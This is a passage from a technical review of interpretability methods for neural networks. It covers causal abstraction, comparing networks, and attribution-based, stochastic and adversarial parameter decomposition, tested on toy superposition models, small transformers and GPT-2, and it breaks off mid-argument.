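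For DAS, this means swapping a whole subspace can't give the individual directions inside it any special meaning. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the subspace, because it assumes the blocks and the abstraction are already correct. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof uses the freedom to choose them to put information about the whole input into every coordinate.

Zaghw and colleagues illustrated the theorem with artificial data made from two pairs of hidden numbers. They trained a reference autoencoder and ten others, each with two blocks of two coordinates, and kept the four of those ten that reconstructed the data accurately. They changed one of the hidden numbers by editing a block in the reference model, then translated the edit into the other four. The normalized squared error was about 0.007 in the reference model and between 0.009 and 0.012 in the other four. Unlike with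 a typical language model, the structure of the autoencoders matched the process that generated the data, and the researchers had labelled examples, which they used to identify the blocks.

### Comparing networks and stating assumptions

Even if several algorithms fit a network, we can still test whether two networks work in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, do this without identifying the algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't seem to affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, neither the variant nor the other network should be consistently closer. The score is 1 when each is closer half the time and 0 when one is always closer.

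They tried this on transformers that detect whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six hand-written algorithms sorted the list and two counted repetitions. Variants of the same algorithm had high similarity scores, averaging 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the averages within the GPT-2 and Pythia families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But the method still depends on a choice of map, because it requires knowing which parts can safely be changed and measures similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into the other's.

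In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers should state such choices openly. They want researchers who make causal claims to say so in the abstract and name the strategy that supports the claim. In the main text, researchers should list their assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. One assumption of DAS, which a high IIA doesn't test, is that gradient descent has found a real alignment and not an artefact of the search.

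Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a section devoted to these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. They also report finding no such section in a larger set of 30, but the coders for that set read only abstracts and basic publication details, which could hardly show what sections the main text had. The two coders also often disagreed about what counted as partial disclosure. The audit is therefore weak evidence of how common the omission is, but the case for disclosure doesn't depend on it. For example, a DAS paper could state that it assumes a flat subspace and that an equally high IIA on a network with random weights would undermine its claim.

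## Splitting the weights into components that sum to the network

Causal abstraction needs a proposed algorithm, and almost any algorithm will fit if the alignment map is flexible enough. Parameter decomposition starts from the trained weights and tries to split them into parts that each do one job.

Training changes only a network's weights, so any mechanism the network learns must be stored in them. Listing all N weights in a fixed order gives a single vector θ in an N-dimensional space. A parameter component is another vector in the same space, and any of its entries can be non-zero. One component might include weights from forty neurons in layer 2 and two attention heads in layer 5.

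Braun and colleagues also point out that in this space the zero vector does nothing, θ does everything the network does, and a mechanism should lie somewhere in between. A component can work on several directions at once, which suits variables stored in more than one dimension, such as the circle of weekdays.

Several components can contribute to the same weight, so they don't divide the weights into separate sets. A component may even have a positive entry where the network's weight is negative, as long as all the components' entries there sum to that weight.

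### The three requirements

Braun and colleagues look for components P₁, …, P_C that meet three requirements:

- **Faithfulness:** the components sum to the network's weights, so θ = P₁ + … + P_C.
- **Minimality:** on any one input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- **Simplicity:** each component uses as little machinery as possible, measured by the total rank of its matrices.

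Each requirement rules out a different kind of useless decomposition. Without simplicity, a single component equal to θ would qualify. Without minimality, we could make every neuron its own component. Without faithfulness, we could use unrelated networks that happen to give the same outputs. Christensen and Smith (2025) also note in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* that faithfulness limits a decomposition's freedom to learn an alternative to the original weights.

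Components can still sum to θ, and do well on minimality, without having anything to do with how the network works. Suppose we train a separate specialist network for each task that the original can do, and make the last component whatever is left over, θ minus the sum of the specialists. The total is right, and on an arithmetic question the arithmetic specialist alone gives the right answer. To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues add that we must be able to remove the components an input doesn't need in any combination and to any degree. For all masks m_c between 0 and 1,

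f(x | Σ_needed P_c + Σ_others m_c P_c) ≈ f(x | θ),

where f(x | θ) is the output on input x with weights θ. The specialists fail this test. If we remove only the leftover component, the remaining weights are the sum of all the specialists, which will usually compute nothing sensible. Bushnaq and colleagues later made this condition a requirement in its own right.

### Minimum description length

Minimality and simplicity both come from the minimum description length principle, which is to choose the shortest description of the data. Here we want to describe which components the network used on an input and how strongly it used each one.

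Suppose there are C components and recording one strength takes α bits. Listing every strength takes αC bits. If only a few components are active, it is shorter to list just those, although we then need another log₂C bits to identify each one. A component of rank r needs r strengths, so the cost for an input is

L(x) = Σ (log₂C + α × rank(P_c)),

where the sum runs over the active components. The first term rewards using few components and the second rewards simple ones. With 1,024 components and 8-bit strengths, five active components of rank one cost 5 × 18 = 90 bits, compared with 8,192 bits for the full list.

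We can also use the formula to decide when to merge two components. Two rank-one components take 36 bits when both are active, while a merged component of rank two takes 26. When only one is active, it takes 18 bits by itself, but the merged component still takes 26. Merging therefore saves bits on average if both are active on more than 44 per cent of the inputs that use either. In general the threshold is α/(α + log₂C), so the choice of α determines how finely we divide the network. If α is zero, everything merges back into θ.

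Lee Sharkey, who helped develop the method, discussed one consequence with Filan in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. A car's steering wheel and speedometer are both in use whenever the car is moving, so the method would seemingly treat them as one mechanism. Sharkey agreed that the method can separate two mechanisms only if some inputs use one without the other. A decomposition therefore describes a network on a particular set of inputs, and it is informative only if each input leaves most of the network's mechanisms unused.

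Filan also asked why the method counts the components used on each input and not the total number of components. Sharkey replied that training averages over many inputs, which should favour components that several inputs can share. Filan took this to mean that the method relies on the network having a true set of mechanisms to find. Sharkey was undecided, and suggested that the best decomposition of a natural network might be the shortest explanation of what it does.

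### How APD works

Gradient descent can't minimize L(x) directly, because rank and the number of active components are whole numbers that change in jumps. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method that Braun and colleagues introduced, uses smoother substitutes. It starts with random components and repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on an input and calculate the gradient of each output with respect to every weight.
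2. Use the gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. This estimate is the component's attribution.
3. Keep the k components with the largest attributions and add them up to get a new set of weights, κ(x).
4. Run the network again on the same input with the weights κ(x).
5. Adjust the components to reduce the three losses below.

The attribution of component P_c is

A_c(x) = √[(1/d) × Σ (∇f_o(x) · P_c)²],

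where the sum runs over the d outputs and ∇f_o is the gradient of output o. The dot product estimates how far the output would move if we removed the component, assuming that it keeps changing at its current rate all the way.

APD chooses the top components over a whole batch of inputs, so k is the average number of components used per input. Some inputs can use more than k components if others use fewer.

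The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between θ and the sum of all the components. The minimality loss is the difference between the network's outputs in the two runs. It trains the chosen components to reproduce the network's output without the others, which should also make APD more likely to choose them for similar inputs. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also compared hidden activations between the runs, because the components could otherwise learn to produce the same output by a different computation.

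The simplicity loss is

Σ λᵖ,

summed over the singular values λ of every matrix in the active components. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces that read from directions at right angles to each other and write to directions at right angles to each other. Its singular values are the sizes of these pieces, and its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. The power p is at most 1, which makes one large piece cheaper than two small ones. For example, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has the same overall size as one with 1.41 and 0, but at p = 1 the penalties are 2 and 1.41. Braun and colleagues avoid recalculating singular values at every step by storing each matrix as a sum of outer products and penalizing the sizes of those products.

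APD doesn't decompose the network's biases, the constants added after a matrix multiplication. It treats them as one extra component that is always active.

### Five features in two dimensions

The first test was the toy model of superposition, with its pentagon of five feature directions. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is the bias and each column of W is one feature's direction. If the columns have length 1, W is:

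| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

The natural decomposition splits W into five components that sum to it, each of which keeps one column of W and sets the other four to zero. Each component has rank one because it maps a single feature to a single direction in the hidden layer.

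Minimality holds too. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with strength 0.8, and the bias is −0.31 for every output. The hidden state is 0.8 times column 1, or (0.8, 0), and masking the other components can't change it because their features are zero. Masking them can change the readings on the way out, where the network uses W again. If we multiply component 2 by m, the reading for feature 2 becomes m × 0.25. Subtracting 0.31 makes this negative for every m between 0 and 1, so ReLU returns zero. The same goes for feature 5, and the readings for features 3 and 4 are never positive. Output 1 stays at 0.8 − 0.31 = 0.49. We can therefore mask the other four components in any combination without changing the output, but if we remove component 1, it falls to zero.

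To check the attributions, we multiply column 1 by s, which makes output 1 equal to 0.8s² − 0.31. This changes at a rate of 1.6 when s = 1, so component 1 has an attribution of 1.6/√5 ≈ 0.72. The other four components have attributions of zero. APD would pick the right component but overestimate the effect of removing it. The gradient implies that the output would fall by 1.6, over three times the true change of 0.49.

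Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, can't find these components. It gives at most as many pieces as the matrix's smaller dimension, so here it gives two. The two singular values of this W are equal, so any pair of perpendicular axes works equally well. If we choose the horizontal and vertical axes, the pieces are the two rows of the table. Features 3 and 4 have the same entry in row 1, so the network needs both pieces to tell them apart.

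Braun and colleagues ran APD on this network and on a larger one that stores 40 features in ten dimensions. For each column of W, they found the component whose matching column pointed in the most similar direction, and compared the lengths of the two columns.

| Network | Average cosine similarity | Average length relative to W |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |

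The directions are almost exactly right, but the components are 7 to 11 per cent too short. Since all the components still sum to W, the missing part of each column must be in components meant for other features. Braun and colleagues suspect that interference between features causes this shrinkage. When several features are present, the network's output contains small errors, and the active components learn a little of each other's columns to reproduce those errors. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) report in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that the method's successor avoids the problem.

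Braun and colleagues also had to calculate the attributions from the sum of the components, rather than from the original network, to get the five-feature result. This change did not help in their other experiments. They describe training in this small space as very brittle.

### A hundred functions in fifty neurons

In the pentagon network, each mechanism corresponds to one column of a matrix. The next test was harder because it used the network whose 50 neurons jointly compute 100 functions. Its inputs lay between −1 and 1, and each was non-zero only 1 per cent of the time. For every input xᵢ, it had to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A fixed random matrix spread the inputs over a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, and the transpose of that matrix converted the stream back into 100 outputs. The residual stream supplied the xᵢ term by itself, so the neurons only had to compute the ReLU terms. The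 trained network only approximated the correct outputs, giving about 1.6 instead of 2 for an input of 1.

Braun and colleagues measured how much each neuron contributes to each function by multiplying how strongly the neuron reads that function's input by how strongly it affects the function's output. APD started with 130 components, to allow for some that would never become active. For each of the 100 functions, it found a component that used the same neurons as the original network uses for that function. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey later corrected this result for the matrix that reads from the neurons.

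Braun and colleagues tested whether the components were separate by removing half of them at random. The output barely changed in most cases when they kept the components for the inputs that were present, but the error rose sharply when they removed those components too. This is good evidence that most of the components had specialized. It is weaker than the full condition on ablation, because they removed components completely and tried only random combinations.

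The errors fell into two clusters, because some components also carried part of a second function. Removing such a component did little harm unless the second function's input was present. The cause was partly the choice of k. On average one input is present at a time, but with k = 1 some batches contain more active inputs than APD may select components, and APD then puts two functions into one component. Braun and colleagues used k = 1.28 so that this would almost never happen. Most batches then had components to spare, and APD spread some functions over several of them. When the researchers allowed only one component per input, the error was large for a noticeable minority of functions.

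APD also found components for the individual functions in the two-layer version of the network, where it started with 200 components. The components it found used neurons in both layers, so the method can find mechanisms that cross layers. More components mixed two functions than in the one-layer network. Forcing each component to have rank one in every matrix mostly solved this, since a rank-one matrix doesn't have room for two of these functions. It also let APD use a smaller k without mixing functions.

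APD gave less convincing results on a network the researchers built by hand. The network approximated four wave-like functions, each with ten neurons and a switch to turn it on. The functions shared no neurons, so separating them should have been easy. APD found roughly the right four components, but it put some weights in the wrong ones, and small changes to the training settings gave very different results. Braun and colleagues say they picked the example they show from many runs.

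### Memory, settings and unreliable attributions

APD stores every component as a vector as long as the network's full list of weights. Splitting the 67-million-weight language model that Bushnaq and colleagues later studied into 1,000 components would require storing about 67 billion numbers. If the number of components grew in proportion to the number of weights, memory would grow with the square of the network's size. The attributions also take a lot of computation, because APD needs a separate backward pass for each output, and that model has 50,277 outputs. Braun and colleagues suggest that random sampling could reduce the number of backward passes, and that limiting components to low ranks or fewer layers would save memory.

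Choosing the settings is a more basic problem. Sharkey told Filan that the researchers chose k by searching for values that gave the known answer, which is possible only in a toy network. The experiments therefore show that APD can find the right mechanisms with suitable settings, but not that we could recognize those settings without already knowing the mechanisms. Filan suggested that minimum description length should determine the settings. Sharkey replied that we would still have to decide how much error to accept and how precisely to measure the continuous quantities, and hoped at best for a set of good trade-offs.

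Attributions can also be wrong, because the effect of a small change to the weights may differ greatly from the effect of removing a component. Suppose an attention head compares two tokens, and one component gives the first token a score of 10 while the second has a score of 0. The softmax function, which converts scores into proportions, gives the first token 99.995 per cent of the attention. This proportion hardly responds to small changes in the score, so the gradient-based estimate is that removing the component would lower it by about 0.05 percentage points. Removing the component would actually make both scores 0 and lower the proportion to 50 per cent. Because of such underestimates, APD could leave out a component that the network depends on.

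The simplicity loss adds up ranks over all the matrices, so it penalizes a mechanism spread over two layers more than one that does the same job in a single layer. Braun and colleagues would prefer a measure that doesn't depend on layers, but they don't have one.

### Reconstructing gradients instead of weights

In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) introduced local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), which decomposes the network's gradients rather than its weights. It looks for a set of directions in weight space from which it can rebuild the gradients, using only a few directions for each input. The idea is that if an input doesn't use some part of the weights, small changes to that part don't change the output, so the gradient there is zero.

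L3D computes the gradient g of the divergence between the network's output on one input and a reference, which is its output on another input chosen at random. The gradient shows which changes to the weights would move the first output towards or away from the reference. Chrisman and colleagues also considered a uniform output or the average output as the reference, but they preferred a random example because it preserves the relations between outputs that occur in real data.

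One matrix, V_in, converts g into a score for each direction. L3D keeps the scores with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero, and a second matrix, V_out, converts the result back into a gradient ĝ. Training adjusts both matrices to minimize the relative error,

‖g − ĝ‖/‖g‖.

This is close to a sparse autoencoder for gradients. To save memory, L3D stores each direction in a low-rank form.

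| Network | Directions | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Five features stored in two dimensions | 5 | 19% |
| Ten outputs that are weighted sums of ten inputs, computed through five hidden neurons | 10 | 6.4% |
| Squares of five inputs, computed through four hidden layers | 5 | 32% |
| One attention block of an 8-million-weight model trained on children's stories | 100 | 40% |
| One block of the image classifier MobileNetV3-small | 100 | 23% |

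In the three toy networks, each direction matched one input feature, even where the error was high. In the network of weighted sums, the directions also recovered the true weights with an r² of 0.92. Part of the error arose because Chrisman and colleagues always kept the top 10 per cent of scores. With five directions, that keeps an average of half a direction per input, which is too few. Choosing this percentage in L3D is a similar problem to choosing k.

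They tested the directions by moving the weights along one at a time. In the pentagon network, this mainly affected inputs with the matching feature, and a large enough move could switch off the network's response to that feature. In the network that computes squares, large moves also affected other inputs, but much less than the relevant ones.

The directions in the story model were often easy to describe. One mattered most after "Once upon", where the next word is "a", and another after "Thank", where it is "you". Chrisman and colleagues chose which ten to discuss in the main text, but they also list the others and judge most of them interpretable. These descriptions cover what a direction affects, but little of how the attention block produces the effect. The researchers ask whether we learn any more from a circuit that we can describe only by its end result than we do from a feature.

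Chrisman and colleagues had applied L3D to parts of real models, while Braun and colleagues had used APD only on toy networks. But L3D's directions don't sum to the weights, so they don't account for everything the network has learned. The sign of a direction is also arbitrary, and we can't remove a direction from the network as we can remove a component. Because L3D depends on gradients at the trained weights, it may miss a mechanism whose effect appears only after a large change, as in the attention example. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that gradients work as well as they do because large networks have more weights than they need, so small changes in many directions do no harm. A network with more tightly packed mechanisms might not have this property.

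## Learning which weight components each input needs

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) avoids APD's preset number of active components and its unreliable attributions. Bushnaq and colleagues train small networks to predict which weight components an input needs, and test the predictions by removing random amounts of the others.

### How SPD works

SPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of C rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

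W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ.

Subcomponent c measures how far the matrix's input activation vector points along v_c, and writes that amount along u_c. The number of subcomponents, C, can exceed the matrix's rank, as the pentagon network requires. For a matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, each subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, far fewer than an APD component.

One training step goes like this:

1. Run the original network on an input x and record its output and the activation vector a that enters each matrix.
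2. For each subcomponent, calculate v_c · a and feed this one number into a small neural network that belongs to that subcomponent. Clip the result to lie between 0 and 1. This is the subcomponent's causal importance, g_c.
3. Draw a random number r_c between 0 and 1 and calculate the mask m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c.
4. Replace each matrix with W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ and run the network on x again.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the small networks to reduce the losses below.

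The mask is equally likely to fall anywhere between g_c and 1. If g_c is 1, the subcomponent always stays whole. If g_c is 0, the mask may remove any fraction of it, from none to all.

The total loss has four terms:

L = L_faithfulness + β₁L_output + β₂L_layerwise + β₃L_importance.

The faithfulness loss is the same as APD's, averaged over the N original weights:

L_faithfulness = (1/N) Σ (W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ)²,

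where the outer sum runs over every entry of every matrix. The output loss compares the two runs:

L_output = D(f(x | W′), f(x | W)).

Here D can be the squared error or, for a language model, the KL divergence. Masking every matrix at once makes this comparison noisy, so the layerwise loss repeats it with one matrix masked at a time and averages the results. The last term is a penalty on causal importance,

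L_importance = Σ |g_c(x)|ᵖ,

summed over all the subcomponents. The toy experiments used p = 1 or p = 2. In a sparse autoencoder, a power above 1 would reward splitting one active feature into many weak ones. It doesn't do so here, because if we split a necessary subcomponent in two, both halves are still necessary and the penalty doubles.

Without the penalty, every g_c could be 1, so SPD would never remove anything, and any subcomponents that sum to W would reproduce the output perfectly. Without the output and layerwise losses, every g_c would fall to 0, and the subcomponents could again be any set that sums to W. Without the faithfulness loss, SPD could learn weights that differ from W but give the same outputs.

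Together, the losses push each g_c as low as it can go without damaging the output. If g_c is too low, some of the random masks damage the output, and gradient descent raises g_c or changes the subcomponent. In the attention example that APD got wrong, with g_c at 0, about three masks in ten would lower the first token's share of the attention from almost 100 per cent to below 95 per cent, so SPD would detect that the component matters.

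Removing only one subcomponent with high causal importance doesn't always change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the network may compensate for the loss. If either of two subcomponents can do a job alone, SPD can give one of them an importance of 0, but not both, because some masks would then remove both.

### The pentagon and an identity matrix

Bushnaq and colleagues first tried SPD on the two networks that store more features than they have dimensions. For the pentagon network, they started with 20 subcomponents. Five came to match the columns of W, and the other 15 shrank to almost zero. They then made the task harder by inserting an identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, between the network's two uses of W.

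| Network | Cosine similarity to W (SPD) | Length relative to W (SPD) | Length relative to W (APD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.893 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 1.000 | 1.010 | 0.935 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, with identity matrix | 1.000 | 0.992 | – |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, with identity matrix | 1.000 | 1.031 | – |

SPD recovered the directions almost perfectly and the lengths to within about 3 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's shrinkage to its simplicity loss, which directly penalizes the size of each component, rather than to interference between features. SPD penalizes only causal importance, and this penalty has little effect on size. With an importance of 0.95, for example, the masks can remove at most 5 per cent of a subcomponent.

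The two-by-two identity matrix has rank two, so building it takes at least two rank-one pieces. Every feature passes through it, so both pieces should be necessary on almost every input. SPD found exactly two, in addition to the five for W. Their individual directions have no meaning, because many other pairs also sum to the identity matrix. In the larger network, SPD found ten pieces for the identity matrix. APD failed on this task.

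We can use this network to see why the masks have to be random. Suppose we always set each mask exactly to g_c. We could then use five subcomponents of the form w wᵀ, where w is the unit vector along one of the five feature directions. Each one returns its own feature's vector unchanged, so an input with one feature would need one subcomponent instead of two. These five matrices sum to 2.5 times the identity matrix, but we could bring the total back to the identity by adding two subcomponents, one along each axis, that sum to −1.5 times the identity, and giving them an importance of 0.

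If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, its own subcomponent gives the correct vector, (1, 0). But this decomposition fails under random masks because they also let through parts of the other six subcomponents, so the first coordinate could be anything from −0.5 to 2.5. With the true decomposition, SPD has to keep two subcomponents active, but the output is always right.

### One part or a hundred

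The network that handles 100 functions with 50 neurons has two trained matrices. W_in maps the residual stream to the neurons, and W_out maps the neurons back to the stream. SPD split W_in into 100 subcomponents, one for each function, whose weights from the inputs to the neurons nearly matched those of the original network. It split W_out into 50 subcomponents, but these were active together whichever function the input required, so Bushnaq and colleagues count them as a single part of rank 50. APD had split the same matrix into about 100 parts, roughly one for each function.

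SPD's three developers, who had all worked on APD, write that they were originally unsure which answer to expect for W_out, but now believe APD's was wrong because k was poorly chosen. With k at 1.28, a component that every input needed would have left an average of only 0.28 components for the functions themselves, so APD could hardly have found a single shared component.

The number of dimensions is another reason to keep W_out as a single part instead of splitting it into 100. No ReLU follows W_out to erase small errors, so a piece u vᵀ leaves the output unchanged only if v is at right angles to the neurons' activations. To serve just one function, v would have to be at right angles to the activation patterns of the other 99. Those patterns will generally fill all 50 dimensions, so no such direction exists. Each of the 100 parts must therefore add something on inputs it isn't meant for,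 and removing some of them but not others changes the output. W_in doesn't have this problem because its 100 input directions lie in a 1,000-dimensional space, which has room for a direction that responds to one input and not to the others.

The strength of the penalty, β₃, still affects the decomposition. When Bushnaq and colleagues set it too high, W_out broke up into roughly one subcomponent for each function, much as it had with APD. They could tell this was wrong because the causal importances fell far below 1 and the output losses rose. When β₃ was too low, a single input activated many subcomponents of W_in. They argue that in ideal conditions any penalty above zero would give the right decomposition. But one of these conditions is that unused mechanisms have no effect on the output, which is rarely true when features overlap.

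This case shows how uncertain the "ground truth" of a toy network can be. In the pentagon network, we can work out the right pieces from the weights and check by hand that the others are removable. In the network with 50 neurons, the designers chose the 100 functions, but training determined how the network handles them, so the designers didn't know whether W_out contained one mechanism or a hundred. They relied first on APD's output and then on SPD's to decide, so SPD's agreement with the corrected answer is not an independent test of SPD. The dimension argument is better evidence because it uses neither method, though it assumes that we should be able to remove unneeded mechanisms in any combination, which is part of how both methods define a mechanism.

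SPD gave similar results when the neurons were in several layers. In the two-layer network, both input matrices split into subcomponents for the 100 functions, and the two output matrices formed one part of rank 50 that spanned both layers. Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed a new three-layer network with 51 neurons and 102 functions, whereas APD had struggled with anything deeper than two layers. They gave SPD 100 subcomponents per matrix in the one-layer network, but 400 in the two-layer network and 500 in the three-layer one, so in the deeper networks it could have found far more than one per function.

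These results depended on the random seed. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' effects were also slightly too large, and the researchers don't know why. SPD by itself doesn't find mechanisms that cross layers, since each subcomponent lies in a single matrix. The researchers grouped the subcomponents by the inputs that needed them, which was easy because they already knew the functions. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced an explicit grouping method only in their later work on a language model.

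### What the fifty neurons were computing

Even the list of functions was incomplete. The residual stream was meant to supply the xᵢ in each output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), but the inputs enter it along random directions that overlap slightly, so reading one back also picks up a little of the others. If E is the matrix that writes the inputs x into the stream, the stream returns EᵀEx instead of x. The neurons therefore have to supply

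ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE

and I is the identity matrix. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, argue that this accidental second term explains the network's apparent success.

The baseline is a network that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the other 50. When an ignored function's input is present, the average squared error is 1/6, so the baseline's average over all 100 functions is 0.083. The 2025 version of *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* reports an error of about 0.06 for the trained network, which seemed to mean that it was computing more than 50 functions. Braun and colleagues had supposed that the residual stream helped with training but did not cause the lower error.

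Bhagat and colleagues removed the stream and trained the neurons directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, so they could choose M. With rare inputs and M set to zero, the network did no better than one that ignores half the functions. It did better when M contained random numbers, and the advantage grew until the typical size of those numbers reached about 0.03. They also trained a network with M and then continued its training without M. Its error immediately rose to at least the level of ignoring half the functions, so M was doing more than helping the network find a good solution.

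The neurons read and write mostly along the 50 directions that M favours most, which suggests that much of the gain comes from approximating Mx. However, Bhagat and colleagues have not fully explained the trained network. The weights they constructed from M alone had a lower error than the network that computes 50 functions perfectly, but a higher error than the trained network.

SPD's decomposition could still be correct despite this finding, because the trained weights still respond to all 100 inputs. But the network is no longer good evidence that APD or SPD can separate functions computed in superposition, where a network computes more functions than it has neurons. The finding also weakens one of Bushnaq and colleagues' reasons for preferring SPD's account of W_out, that it better matched an unpublished theory of computation in superposition.

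In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) changed the task to make sharing neurons worthwhile. They removed the residual connection, so that M is zero, and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Suppose one network gets half of its outputs right and is off by 0.5 on the rest, while another is off by 0.35 on all of them. Their average squared errors are almost the same, 0.125 and 0.123, but their average fourth-power errors are 0.031 and 0.015, so the second network does much better under the new loss.

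The trained network handled all 100 functions about equally well. Its loss was about one twenty-sixth that of the best superposition-free alternative they tried. Each function uses five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron serves ten to twelve functions. The output matrix is very close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix, which is the nearest thing to a matrix that undoes it. To check this account, they copied the activation values that one function produced on its neurons onto the neurons of another function that uses the same number of neurons. The second function's output was always the largest. A description with three adjustable numbers, plus the list of which neurons each function uses, gave a loss only 13 per cent above the trained network's.

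Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test APD and SPD on this network, but have not yet reported results. This should be a fairer test than the original, because they worked out most of the mechanism without either method. We expect SPD to leave the output matrix as a single part here too, because of the dimension argument.

### From toy networks to GPT-2

In a language model, the same word may matter in one place and not in another. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first to how the model processes "manager". SPD's original predictors process each token separately, so they may give both occurrences the same importance. Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer that lets the predictors use information from other tokens.

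They tested this version on a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLP blocks. Its input is a sequence of tokens with a special marker at a random position and again at the end, and it must predict the token that followed the first marker. It does this with the two-step process behind an induction head. In the first layer, the token after the first marker attends to that marker and stores the information that it follows the marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to that token and copies it.

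Each head's query and key matrices together determine where it attends, and its value matrix determines what information it copies. SPD found one subcomponent in each of these matrices except the second layer's value matrix, where it found 11. About five of those were active at the token to be copied. Christensen and Smith think the model needs several because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The subcomponents were active mostly at the positions where the two-step process requires them. When the researchers removed the position information from the first layer's query, attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09, which supports their view that the first head finds the marker by its position.

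With only the important subcomponents active, the output was almost identical to the original (a divergence of about 0.0001). The attention pattern matched closely in the second layer (0.002) but much less well in the first (0.385). Some of the difference may be harmless, since the final answer depends on the first head's attention at only one position. We can't determine this from the output losses, because they compare only the model's final predictions.

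Christensen and Smith then applied SPD to GPT-2 small, using just two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, most of the model's weights are unnecessary, and SPD can use the spare subcomponents to build a new shortcut to the right answer. For example, a few subcomponents in the last layer could write "golf". To discourage this, the researchers added losses that replace only a random selection of layers, so a shortcut can't rely on any particular layer.

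SPD found 96 active subcomponents. This understates how much of the model is in use, because an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still spreads its attention evenly over the tokens. In the first MLP block, two subcomponents were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Christensen and Smith suppressed the corresponding directions in the original weights by replacing W with

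W − (ûᵀWv̂) û v̂ᵀ,

where û and v̂ are the write and read directions scaled to length 1. This greatly reduced the probability of the correct sport but had little effect on a set of 100 other facts. For Bryant, the largest reduction required suppressing directions for both the first and the last name.

They suggest that the first MLP block may store these facts. After the suppression, the model could still complete "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods". They take this as a sign that they had removed only the link from athlete to sport. But that prompt doesn't contain the name, so a subcomponent that responds to "Woods" in the input would be inactive. The model would give the same answer even if the subcomponent carried all the model's information about Woods. Asking about his nationality, for instance, would help distinguish these possibilities.

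Christensen and Smith also give an example of why a successful edit doesn't locate a fact. When they removed the entire MLP block where editing the Bryant fact works best, the model still predicted "basketball". They can't use this check on the first block, because removing that block leaves the model unable to predict anything.

They describe their evaluation as qualitative and specific to these tasks, and acknowledge that the right answer is hard to establish even for a small transformer. They also did not test whether the decomposition would hold up under the most damaging masks. Bushnaq and colleagues later pointed out that no application of SPD had measured this, and they used such masks in training SPD's successor.

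## Adversarial ablation and the decomposition of a language model

SPD checks its predictions with random masks, which measure the average damage from removing subcomponents that an input doesn't need. A carefully chosen mask can do far more damage. In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which searches for damaging masks during training, and used it to decompose a small language model.

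### Removing parts in any combination

Suppose on some input, component A raises the score of the word "blue" by 5 and component B lowers it by 5. If we remove both, the output stays the same, so a method that only removes all the unneeded components together could mark both as unneeded. But removing A alone lowers the score by 5, and removing B alone raises it by 5. VPD requires that we can remove unneeded components in any combination and to any degree, so A and B both count as needed.

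Random masks would expose this pair because they usually leave A and B at different strengths, but they could easily miss the same problem when it involves many components. Suppose 500 components each raise the score by 0.1 and another 500 each lower it by 0.1. Random masks weaken both groups by about half, so the score typically changes by only about 0.9. Removing only the 500 components that lower the score would raise it by 50.

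The requirement also excludes decompositions that have nothing to do with how the network works. Braun and colleagues' example had one specialist network per task. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a more extreme version, with a separate component for every text in the training data. Each component is chosen to produce the network's output on its own text when used alone, and it has an importance of 1 on that text and 0 on all the others. A leftover component again makes the total right. This decomposition is a lookup table, which we could build without looking inside the network and which has no output for a new text.

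The lookup table fails as soon as we keep some of the supposedly unneeded components. For example, if we keep the components for two texts, the network runs on the sum of two unrelated sets of weights, so we have no reason to expect the right output on either text.

If a decomposition does meet the requirement, we can combine explanations of single inputs. Let S₁ be the set of components that input x₁ needs and S₂ the set that x₂ needs. On x₁, it makes no difference whether we keep the extra components in S₂, and the same is true the other way round:

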